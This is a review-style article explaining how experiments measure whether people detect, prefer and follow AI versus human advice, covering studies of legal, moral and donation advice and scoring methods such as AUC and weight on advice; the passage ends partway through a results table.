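# Recognising AI advice and preferring it: what experiments in ethics, law, medicine and finance show

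## How studies measure whether people detect, prefer and follow machine advice

People now put legal, medical, financial and moral questions to chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to write from very large collections of text. Researchers in psychology, law, medicine and economics have responded with experiments that compare machine and human advice on the same question. In several of these experiments, people can tell better than chance which advice came from the machine, and they still rate it above the human advice or act on it as readily. Other experiments find either that people can detect machine advice or that they respond to it this favourably, but not both. Recognising a source, liking its advice and following it are different things, and researchers measure them with different questions and often with different people.

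In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put a British householder's planning problem to a lawyer and to ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The householder wants a metal fence along a neighbour's property, but the council has refused planning permission and insists on plain timber. The lawyer answered that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets the conditions in a 2015 planning order, which limit its height but not its material or colour, with exceptions for national parks, conservation areas and listed buildings. ChatGPT treated the refusal as a sign that the fence broke the rules, cited two statutes, and recommended complying with the council, asking about alternatives and consulting a specialist. The householder might well carry on building after trusting the lawyer, but would stop after trusting ChatGPT. The researchers did not check which answer was legally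 better.

An experimenter can ask a reader at least five things about this pair:

- Who wrote which answer? This tests source detection, which means telling whether a piece of advice came from an AI or a person when nobody says which.
- Which answer is better, with no names attached? A higher rating for one source here is a blind preference.
- Which is better when the page names the lawyer and the machine? A higher rating for one source is now a labelled preference.
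- Would you rather consult a lawyer or a chatbot? The reply, which the experimenter collects before the reader sees any advice, is a stated preference.
- What did you do about the fence? Deference means changing one's decision toward the advice, as distinct from rating it well.

The label effect is the change in a rating or decision caused by naming the source of the same text. Studies measure it by comparing blind with labelled ratings. If readers give ChatGPT's fence answer 7 out of 9 without a label and 6 out of 9 with one, the label effect is minus one point. A gap between the ratings of two labelled answers can come from AI aversion (marking advice down because it seems to come from an AI) or human favouritism (marking advice up because it seems to come from a person), and researchers can't tell which from the gap alone.

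A question that measures preference can be worded as if it measured whether people follow advice. Schneiders and colleagues asked readers to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would "feel confident acting on the advice". Their answers count as preferences because nobody in the study needed the advice or acted on it.

These measures can give different results within the same study. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written the other. Participants rated GPT-4's passages higher overall when they were not told who had written them. Yet their average willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice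 was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). This is not quite a stated preference in the strict sense, because the question came near the end of the survey, when participants already knew that a chatbot had written half of what they had read.

People can follow AI advice without recognising that an AI wrote it. In an experiment by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, people read a piece of advice and then reported the result of a die roll. Reporting higher numbers earned them more money, which gave them a reason to lie. Among those who were not told who had written the advice, 401 of 803 (49.93%) guessed its source correctly, about what chance would produce. The content of the advice affected reports much more than its authorship did. After advice that encouraged dishonesty, the average report was 4.59 when an AI had written it and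 4.58 when a person had. After advice that encouraged honesty, the averages were 4.00 and 3.92 respectively.

People can also prefer an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. Participants rated ChatGPT more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is a large gap in this kind of research. Donations averaged £25.8 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. None of these differences was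 statistically significant, so there is little sign that either kind of adviser changed the average donation.

### Earlier tests and two earlier findings

Detection has the longest history of the five. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The paper also considers an objection that is important for studies of advice, which is that an interrogator could set sums and recognise the machine by "its deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes,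 which a machine built to give good advice has no reason to do.

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics. In their Moral Turing Test, as Aharoni and colleagues describe it, a judge tries to tell a machine's moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail this test because its answers seem better than a human's, the same weakness as in Turing's arithmetic example. Allen and colleagues therefore added a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. The original test measures whether judges can detect the source and the comparative test measures which answers they prefer, so a machine can fail the first and pass the second with the same answers.

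A separate line of research, on statistical forecasts, produced two findings whose names are still used in the debate. The first is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business school applicants had gone on to do. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would decide their bonus. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including errors, chose it less often than those who had not. Choosing the human was costly, because the human forecasts contained 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the business school task and nearly twice the model's error in a task about airline traffic. In three of the four studies where the comparison was possible, the reluctance held even among participants who had seen the model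 outperform the human.

The second finding, algorithm appreciation, is the opposite of the first. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimates about a picture and forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

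The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the aversion studies, people who had not watched the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in the human's, and people lost confidence in the model when they saw it make errors. Someone who reads a single chatbot answer and never learns how it turned out is like the people who had not watched. Neither line of research needed to test whether people could detect the source of advice, because a forecast of 62 looks the same whoever produced it, and the participants knew, or believed they knew, where it came from. Detection became a practical question once machines gave their advice in paragraphs.

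### Scoring detection

Suppose readers label each text in a mix of AI and human writing as "AI" or "human". A hit is an AI text labelled "AI", and a false alarm is a human text labelled "AI". The hit rate alone means very little, because a reader who labels everything "AI" gets every hit without recognising anything. Psychologists use the term "response bias" for this tendency to favour one answer whatever the text, and a fair detection score has to remove it.

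The usual score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that readers judge a randomly chosen human text more human than a randomly chosen AI text; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take readers who call 60% of AI texts AI and 42% of human texts AI, and draw one text of each kind at random:

- The readers mark both texts correctly with probability 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348. They have put the pair in the right order.
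- They give both texts the same mark with probability (0.60 × 0.42) + (0.40 × 0.58) = 0.484. The pair is a tie, and a coin toss would settle half of the ties correctly, which adds 0.242.
- They mark both texts wrongly with probability 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168, which adds nothing.

The total is 0.348 + 0.242 = 0.59. The same sum reduces to a formula:

AUC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.60 − 0.42) / 2 = 0.59

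More suspicious readers might label 90% of AI texts as AI, but also 72% of human texts. A headline writer could truthfully report that they caught nine in ten AI texts, but by the formula their AUC is again 0.59.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how sure the reader was, so the formula tends to understate real ability. Schneiders and colleagues therefore used a six-point scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". Each point on the scale can serve as a cut-off between the two verdicts, and each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Plotting and joining these pairs of rates gives a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. The study counted the lawyer's texts as the thing to detect, which doesn't change the area. Its 110 readers averaged 0.59, the same as in the worked example. They could reliably do better than chance, but would still put a lawyer's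 text and a ChatGPT text in the wrong order about four times in ten. Individual scores varied widely, but each person judged only nine texts of each kind, so some of the spread must be luck.

Aharoni and colleagues instead showed participants the two passages side by side, told them that a computer had generated one, and asked which. Participants could not call both texts AI, so a general suspicion of machines could not inflate their scores, and the share of correct answers is on roughly the same scale as an AUC. That share ranged from 58% to 82% depending on the pair. Comparing two answers to the same question is easier than judging texts one by one, so the gap between these scores and the AUC of 0.59 for legal texts does not show that the source of moral passages is easier to identify.

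### Scoring deference

Most research on advice-taking uses the judge-adviser system, a design that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The participant, whom researchers call the judge, makes a first estimate of some quantity, receives an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The score is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

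weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 150 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 50 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, and if the two are close, a small shift can produce a very large weight.

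People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to weight their own opinion above the adviser's, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reported that the average weight on advice commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3. A weight of 0.25 on a machine's advice therefore doesn't show AI aversion unless the same people, or people like them, give more weight to a human's advice. Himmelstein and Budescu also model advice-taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising, which an average can hide. If six people in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it fully, the average weight is 0.4 even though nobody compromised.

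Much of the advice people seek from chatbots contains no number. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT suggested an amount in 63.9% of its conversations and human advisers in 33.3% of theirs, so the formula could not be applied to many participants. Maier and colleagues instead compared final donations between groups, and in a further analysis accounted for what each person had meant to give before the chat. Leib and colleagues likewise compared average die reports. These comparisons show whether advice shifted a group's responses, but not how much of the distance towards the advice any one person moved.

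None of these scores measures whether a person was right to move toward the advice. Someone who gives a weight of 1 to bad advice shows over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when their own judgment or another source would have been right. The ideal is calibrated trust, which means relying on an adviser more where it is more accurate. To test for that, researchers need to know the right answers.

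### What "they detect it yet prefer it" can mean

Evidence for this claim comes in three strengths, depending on who did the detecting and when.

The evidence that people recognise machine advice and still prefer it is weakest when different people do the two tasks. In the legal study, the 110 people who guessed the source were not the people who had rated the advice. This design can show that the texts carry recognisable traces of their origin and that readers on average favour the machine's, but not that any one person both recognises machine text and prefers it. For example, a population might contain 20 people in every 100 who always recognise machine text and mark it down by a point, and 80 who cannot recognise it and mark it up by a point. One sample from this population would rate machine text 0.6 points higher on average, and another, asked to guess the source, would average an AUC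 of 0.60. The published summary would be that people detect machine text yet prefer it, although nobody in the population does both. Schneiders and colleagues conclude cautiously that the experiments, taken together, suggest that raters might have been aware of the source.

A study can measure preference and detection in the same people at different times to check whether those who prefer machine advice can also recognise it. Aharoni and colleagues had every participant rate the passages blind and only afterwards guess which ones came from the computer. About 80% guessed right more than half the time, and at least half favoured GPT-4's passages overall, so at least about three in ten participants did both. The design doesn't show whether anyone recognised the machine's passages while rating them. Before the researchers mentioned a computer, they asked participants who they thought had written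 the passages, and only seven of the 286 named a non-human source. Participants' later success may even depend on their earlier preference, because a reader who learns that a machine wrote one of two passages may guess that it was the one they remember as more polished.

A study can show that people prefer machine advice despite knowing its source only if they know the source when they rate the advice. The donation experiment meets this condition for the machine, since everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed that they were talking to an LLM. But the researchers had told them so, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can detect machine advice themselves. Each person also had just one adviser, so the preference is a difference between two groups' ratings rather than a comparison that any participant made. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed that they were doing so, although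 they had been truthfully told this. ChatGPT still received higher ratings when the researchers included only participants who believed what they had been told about their adviser.

A researcher who wants to study both detection and the effect of knowing the source can leave the labels off and ask readers to guess the source straight after each rating. But from the second text onward, every reader will be on the lookout for machines. Labels also have a drawback, because people may give the rating they think they ought to give. Schneiders and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their legal study, where a separate group of 50 people rated both sorts of advice with the true source printed above each answer. In that group, ChatGPT's lead among readers who weren't told the source shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

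## Moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students

Aharoni and colleagues had readers both rate moral passages by GPT-4 and by students, without being told the source, and guess which were which. In predictions registered before the study, they expected readers to rate GPT-4's passages higher but to guess the source no better than chance. Readers did rate GPT-4's passages higher, but they guessed the source better than chance.

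These passages are advice only in a loose sense. Each is a judgment of a stranger's action. Nobody had asked for guidance, and the readers had no decision to make.

### Ten acts, twenty passages

Five of the ten acts break a moral rule, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or hitting a pizza boy. The other five break only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. To get the human passages, the researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act is or is not wrong. Two raters then picked the best answers, looking for at least 150 characters, at least one moral reason, a view they agreed with, and good overall quality.

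GPT-4 received the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each. Its answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to be direct and to stay under 600 characters. The final passages averaged 405 characters for GPT-4 and 324 for the students, so GPT-4's were still 25% longer. The researchers also corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers had started that way.

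The two passages about the gunpoint robbery show how similar a pair could be. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man, whether or not he pulled the trigger, and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the threat violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. Both condemn the robbery for the harm to the victim and for the robber's motive, and they differ mainly in vocabulary.

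The researchers recruited readers through Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched the sample to the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 299 people who completed the survey (the figure in the paper's abstract), 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, leaving 286 for the analysis. They reported little recent chatbot use, averaging 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked how often they had talked to a language model in the past 30 days.

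### How strongly readers preferred GPT-4

Readers answered ten questions about each pair, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more morally virtuous. They could choose either passage or "no preference". The researchers scored a choice of GPT-4's passage as −1, the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0, then added up the scores for each question across the ten pairs. A reader who always thought GPT-4's passage more intelligent would score −10 on intelligence.

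The median reader's average score across the ten questions was −1.40. GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence (a mean of −2.96), rationality (−2.40) and agreement (−2.10). It was smaller on trustworthiness (−1.54), virtue (−1.17), fairness (−1.12) and being a better person (−1.08). There was almost no difference on compassion (0.01), and no reliable difference in how biased or how emotional the passages seemed.

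The paper calls the overall effect large, with r = −0.64. This number comes from dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of readers:

r = −10.88 / √286 = −0.64

It mostly reflects how consistently readers leaned to the same side. Most readers favoured GPT-4, but the typical reader did so by a small margin. A reader who never chose "no preference" would score −1.40 by picking GPT-4's passage an average of 5.7 times out of ten and the student's 4.3 times. Even on intelligence, the mean is equivalent to a split of about 6.5 to 3.5.

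Attitudes about AI had almost no effect on these ratings. After rating all the pairs, 153 readers said they thought university undergraduates had written the passages, and only seven named a non-human source. The list of answers didn't include a computer. Readers had to choose "some other source" and specify it, so someone who briefly suspected a computer might still have ticked "undergraduates". Even so, very few readers can have consciously raised or lowered a rating because they thought a machine had written the passage.

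### How often readers picked out GPT-4

When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half of the passages, 72.4% of readers found this very or extremely believable. Their success at identifying the chatbot's passages varied from pair to pair.

| Act | Kind of rule broken | Readers who picked GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Trying on a shirt in a store | Convention | 82% |
| Wearing a T-shirt to a funeral | Convention | 81% |
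| Robbing someone at gunpoint | Moral | 79% |
| Charging a credit card | Moral | 77% |
| Hitting a pizza boy | Moral | 75% |
| Eating with fingers at a restaurant | Convention | 72% |
| A man wearing a skirt to the office | Convention | 66% |
| Eating in the boss's office | Convention | 62% |
| Shooting a dog | Moral | 59% |
| Setting a fire | Moral | 58% |

The average across the pairs is 71%, and the median reader got seven out of ten right. After the researchers corrected for running ten tests, only the result for the fire was not reliably different from chance.

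In the same paper, 80.1% of readers were right more than half the time, meaning on at least six pairs out of ten. This figure is easy to mistake for the accuracy rate, which was about nine percentage points lower. Reynolds (2024) reports the 80.1% correctly in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, a summary for the British Psychological Society. The right benchmark for it is about 38% rather than 50%, because about 38% of people would get six or more right by tossing a coin for each pair. The result is well above that, so the ability to pick out GPT-4 was common in the sample. Older and younger readers did about equally well, and education, politics and recent experience with language models did not predict accuracy.

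Readers expressed their preference before anyone mentioned a computer, and they recognised the AI's writing only after that cue. Someone who reads a single moral argument online gets no such cue and has no second passage to compare it with.

In general questions about AI at the end of the survey, readers were not only reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice but also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (mean 2.62 out of 5). They wanted fairly strong regulation of the moral information that chatbots share (3.44). These answers don't contradict their ratings of GPT-4, which they had judged against students they didn't know. When asked about their willingness to consult a chatbot, they were given no alternative, so they may have compared it with a friend, a priest or their own conscience.

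### What gave GPT-4 away

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 failed the detection test because its passages seemed better than the students'. They think readers may have taken higher quality as a sign that a machine wrote the passage, but they don't claim that readers consciously believed machines to be morally superior. When explaining their guesses in writing, 68.2% of readers referred at least once to how rational or emotional the passages were, and they mostly described the computer's as more rational and less emotional. This matches the earlier ratings, in which readers judged GPT-4's passages more rational before anyone suspected that a computer was involved.

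The published results do not show whether readers identified GPT-4 more often in the pairs where they had preferred it. The closest available evidence is a comparison between moral and conventional acts. GPT-4's lead was about twice as large on moral acts as on conventional ones (medians of −0.90 and −0.40, on a scale from −5 to +5). If readers had recognised GPT-4 by the superiority of its evaluations, they should have identified it more often in the moral pairs. They identified it slightly less often there, with about 70% correct against 73% for the conventional pairs. Five pairs of each kind are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison does not support the superiority explanation.

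When the researchers listed possible differences between the human and computer passages, 70% of readers ticked word choice and 70% ticked length. Those answers came after the reveal, and people are often wrong about how they reached a judgment, so they show only what readers thought had helped them. Readers might also have used a recurring style as a clue without noticing. GPT-4 wrote all ten computer passages, while the ten human passages came from a pool of 68, and everyone had read all twenty by the time of the guessing task. GPT-4's passages also varied less in length, from 331 to 467 characters, compared with 192 to 560 for the students' passages.

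In other respects, the researchers made detection harder than it would be in ordinary use. Without the 600-character limit, GPT-4's answers would have stood out by their length, and without the editing, nearly all of them would have opened with the same phrase. The 71% figure therefore applies to short, edited passages in pairs, and the rate could be higher or lower in other settings.

### Style or moral reasoning

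The blind ratings leave open whether readers were responding to GPT-4's moral reasoning or to its prose. Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* that it was the prose. Their critique appeared in *Scientific Reports*, which had also published the original study. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarise the critique as finding that specialised language and advanced "psycholinguistic features" (measurable properties of wording) can predispose people to see an artificial agent as morally superior.

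Aharoni and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias published a reply alongside the critique. Liew and colleagues cite both for the view that wording affects these perceptions more than the quality of the reasoning does, so the two sides may be closer than the critique's title implies. The researchers had already acknowledged in the original paper that they had not matched the passages for length, and that style and content may be hard to separate because people use word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is.

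The original ratings fit the critique fairly well. GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, which readers can infer from fluent, formal writing. Its lead was less than half as large on virtue, fairness and being a better person, which are closer to moral quality, and it had no lead on compassion. Seeming intelligent may also make a chatbot seem more moral. Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot, and those who saw such systems as more intelligent also saw them as more moral. The survey involved no real conversations and can't show which belief came first, but the result is what one would expect if an articulate answer made its author seem more moral.

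The agreement ratings are harder to attribute to style, because agreement should depend on what a passage claims. But when both passages reach the same verdict, as they do about the robbery, readers who must say which one they agree with more can compare little besides the reasons and how well each passage expresses them.

The robbery pair also shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A critic can count GPT-4's phrase "right to safety and personal autonomy" as style because it is formal. But it is also a moral reason, since it identifies what the robber violated even if nobody was physically hurt, and the student's passage has no equivalent. Plainer words could keep that reason, but cutting the phrase would remove part of the argument. A fair test would rewrite GPT-4's passages in a student's style, and the students' passages in GPT-4's, while keeping every reason.

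*A moral Turing test* (2026) offers less direct evidence. Its participants read justifications for moral judgments by people and by language models, including GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected both which texts they took for AI and which they agreed with. This may help to explain how people can detect machine text and prefer it without recognising superior reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues had removed most of the typing errors and first-person phrases from their passages, but the passages still differed in length.

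### The student baseline

In the blind comparison, readers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of students on an introductory philosophy course. The selection favoured the students, since raters chose the best of their answers while GPT-4 had one attempt at each. Even so, the best short answers from such a class are a low standard for moral guidance, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest repeating the test with passages by graduate students or faculty in philosophy. The study is also limited by its use of only ten pairs of texts. With 286 readers, the averages for these pairs are fairly precise, but another ten pairs could give noticeably different averages, as the spread of detection scores from 58% to 82% suggests.

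*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a much stronger opponent than the university students. Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style, then had it answer twenty of the published dilemmas. All twenty had appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. Unlike the acts in the student study, these dilemmas were real requests for advice.

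In a pilot in autumn 2023, some participants rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, a difference well within the range of chance. Others saw both answers and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. Its lead was clearest among lay people recruited online, who chose it 59.6% of the time. MBA students split almost evenly (51.3% for GPT-4). A panel of ethics scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but that figure is very uncertain because only 11 panellists made these choices. In the main experiment, 212 lay people who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's answer in 53.7% of cases. They rated it 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's, again not a reliable difference.

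GPT-4's lead over Appiah appears smaller than its lead over the students. If "no preference" counts as half a choice for each side, the students' median of −1.40 is equivalent to choosing GPT-4 57% of the time, and the figures for agreement and intelligence are about 60% and 65%. Against Appiah, the figures are 54% to 57%. The comparison is rough, because one study asked about ten qualities and the other about usefulness, but it suggests that GPT-4 did slightly better than a professional, or at least as well. It also complicates the critique, because if GPT-4 had owed its whole lead to style, a well-known writer whose style it was copying should have beaten it comfortably. However, Meincke and colleagues changed both the style and the opponent, so we can't tell from their results which change narrowed the gap.

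Dillion and colleagues found similar results with a newer model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Meincke and colleagues report that people rated its moral advice above that of a representative sample of humans on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness, and also above Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in that test.

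When AI advice is compared with advice from stronger human writers, people may find it harder to recognise, even if they still prefer it. Meincke and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of professional columnists, including Appiah, but could not tell the two apart. They suggest that readers in the student study could recognise the AI's writing because nobody had told GPT-4 to write like a human expert. The students' writing may also have helped, since polished AI prose is easier to spot beside a beginner's work than beside a columnist's.

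## Moral advice when readers suspect or know it comes from AI

Aharoni and colleagues didn't mention a computer until their readers had rated GPT-4's passages. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, instead told 230 people from the start that they would be judging both human and AI answers to a set of dilemmas. These readers agreed less with the answers they thought an AI had written. Yet in the most emotionally demanding dilemmas, they agreed more with the answers an AI had actually written.

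### Agreement with answers that readers suspect

The answers concerned 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The rest were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. For each scenario, 30 people gave a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification, and two versions of GPT-3.5 each answered 30 times. The researchers also made a disguised set of AI answers by having GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's answers, add typos and imitate human examples.

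Each reader guessed who had written each of about 45 answers and said whether they agreed with its verdict and justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older version, 71% with the newer version and a little under 60% with the disguised set, all better than chance. GPT-3.5 often repeated the wording of the question ("Yes, it is appropriate because..."), and readers took the word "appropriate" as a sign of AI. Current models write far less mechanically, so these rates are a poor guide to how often readers would recognise their answers today.

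Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from AI than with those they believed came from people, in all three kinds of scenario. The gap was about two-thirds of a standard deviation in the non-moral scenarios, half in the personal dilemmas and three-tenths in the impersonal ones. The pattern was different when the answers were sorted by who actually wrote them. Readers then agreed more with people in the non-moral scenarios and more with GPT-3.5 in the personal dilemmas, with no reliable difference in the impersonal ones. The disguise made the AI harder to spot but did not reliably change either pattern.

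An invented example shows how readers can favour AI answers while agreeing less with the ones they suspect. Suppose they judge 100 AI answers and 100 human answers, and guess the source correctly 70% of the time:

| Real author | Agreement when readers guess "AI" | Agreement when readers guess "human" | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 66% (70 answers) | 86% (30 answers) | 72% |
| Human | 50% (30 answers) | 70% (70 answers) | 64% |
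| Both | 61% | 75% | 68% |

Readers agree with the AI's answers eight percentage points more often than with the humans' answers, even though they agree 14 points less often with answers they suspect came from AI than with those they think a person wrote. The size of the AI's lead if nobody suspected anything depends on why guesses and agreement are linked. If suspicion makes readers disagree, removing it would raise agreement to 86% for the AI and 70% for the humans, doubling the AI's lead. If readers instead agree with an answer first and then assume a person wrote it, removing the guess would leave the lead at eight points.

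In the personal dilemmas, readers preferred the AI answers despite their suspicion, so they would probably have preferred them without it too. In the non-moral scenarios, readers preferred the human answers, and suspicion may or may not be the reason. Garcia and colleagues did not include a group that was unaware of AI's involvement, and they don't report agreement for each combination of real and believed author.

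Some evidence suggests that readers can agree with an answer before they judge who wrote it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before judging whether a person or an AI had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of quality went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that the reader would call the poem human. Yet readers rated the AI poems higher overall, the same combination as in the personal dilemmas. Asking for the rating first doesn't prove that readers formed it first, because they may start to suspect a machine while still reading. But Garcia and colleagues also suggest that readers may attribute an answer to a person to avoid the discomfort of having sided with a machine.

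The content of the answers could also have led readers both to disagree and to suspect AI. In the disguised set, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" were typical of the AI answers, and readers treated them as signs of AI. Readers also tended to disagree with answers that used such words. A reader who objects to sacrificing one person for five might reject such an answer and, separately, think it sounds like a machine.

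The AI's verdicts may also explain part of its lead in the personal dilemmas. GPT-3.5 less often approved of harming one person to help others in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones, and readers may have shared that view. Garcia and colleagues suggest instead that readers valued the AI's more deliberate reasoning.

### Choosing between GPT-4 and a professional ethicist

To find out what knowledge of the source does by itself, researchers have to decide at random who receives it. Meincke and colleagues did this with GPT-4's and Appiah's answers to the newspaper dilemmas. They divided 642 lay people into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas:

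- One group saw the dilemmas without any answers. Asked to put themselves in the letter-writer's place and choose between advice from a human expert and from "an AI such as ChatGPT", they chose the AI in 27.4% of cases.
- Another group read both answers, with the true source above each. They chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 46.8% of cases.
- The remaining group read both answers without the sources and chose GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases.

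The label effect is the difference between the last two figures, a fall of 6.9 percentage points for GPT-4. Both groups read the same texts and answered the same question, so this is good evidence that knowing the source changed people's choices.

The larger difference, between 27.4% and 46.8%, is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues had predicted that people would become more willing to take AI advice once they had seen how good it was. But they asked the first group whom its members would rather consult and the second which text was more useful, and they acknowledge that the different questions may explain part of the difference. Someone can find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. No one answered both questions, so the figures don't show individuals changing their minds.

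In four of the twenty dilemmas, however, people who read the answers chose GPT-4 less often than the first group, which had not read them. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah's answers to them gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's were abstract.

Meincke and colleagues describe the label effect as algorithm aversion, but their ratings suggest that human favouritism was at least as important. The average usefulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, follow from the coefficients of their statistical model:

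| Adviser | Source hidden | Source shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |

Appiah gained more from the labels than GPT-4 lost, and GPT-4's loss was not statistically reliable. The two columns come from different people, so the exact split is uncertain, but the labels seem to have helped Appiah at least as much as they hurt GPT-4.

Dillion and colleagues also hid the sources when they compared GPT-4o with Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o came out ahead on almost every measure. Scientific American reports that they rated its advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The two did not differ significantly on nuance. A researcher who studies biases in models' moral answers told PsyPost that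 GPT-4o's lead was slight, and warned that appealing advice is not necessarily sounder.

In an earlier study, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Readers found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic. Both results come from comparing the AI with professionals rather than undergraduates.

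### Advice that changes people's own verdicts

Someone can think poorly of an adviser and still be influenced by the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this with ChatGPT in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it.

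The researchers then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of six such answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger into its path. In the "switch" version, diverting the trolley kills one person on another track. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a moral adviser. The advice affected verdicts in both versions, whichever source the researchers named.

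In a follow-up, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people. They also cut the arguments from some of the answers, leaving only a recommendation. These are the shares of participants who judged it right to push the stranger:

| Experiment | Named adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
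|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with arguments | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, with arguments | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Follow-up, with arguments | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Follow-up, with arguments | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Follow-up, no arguments | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
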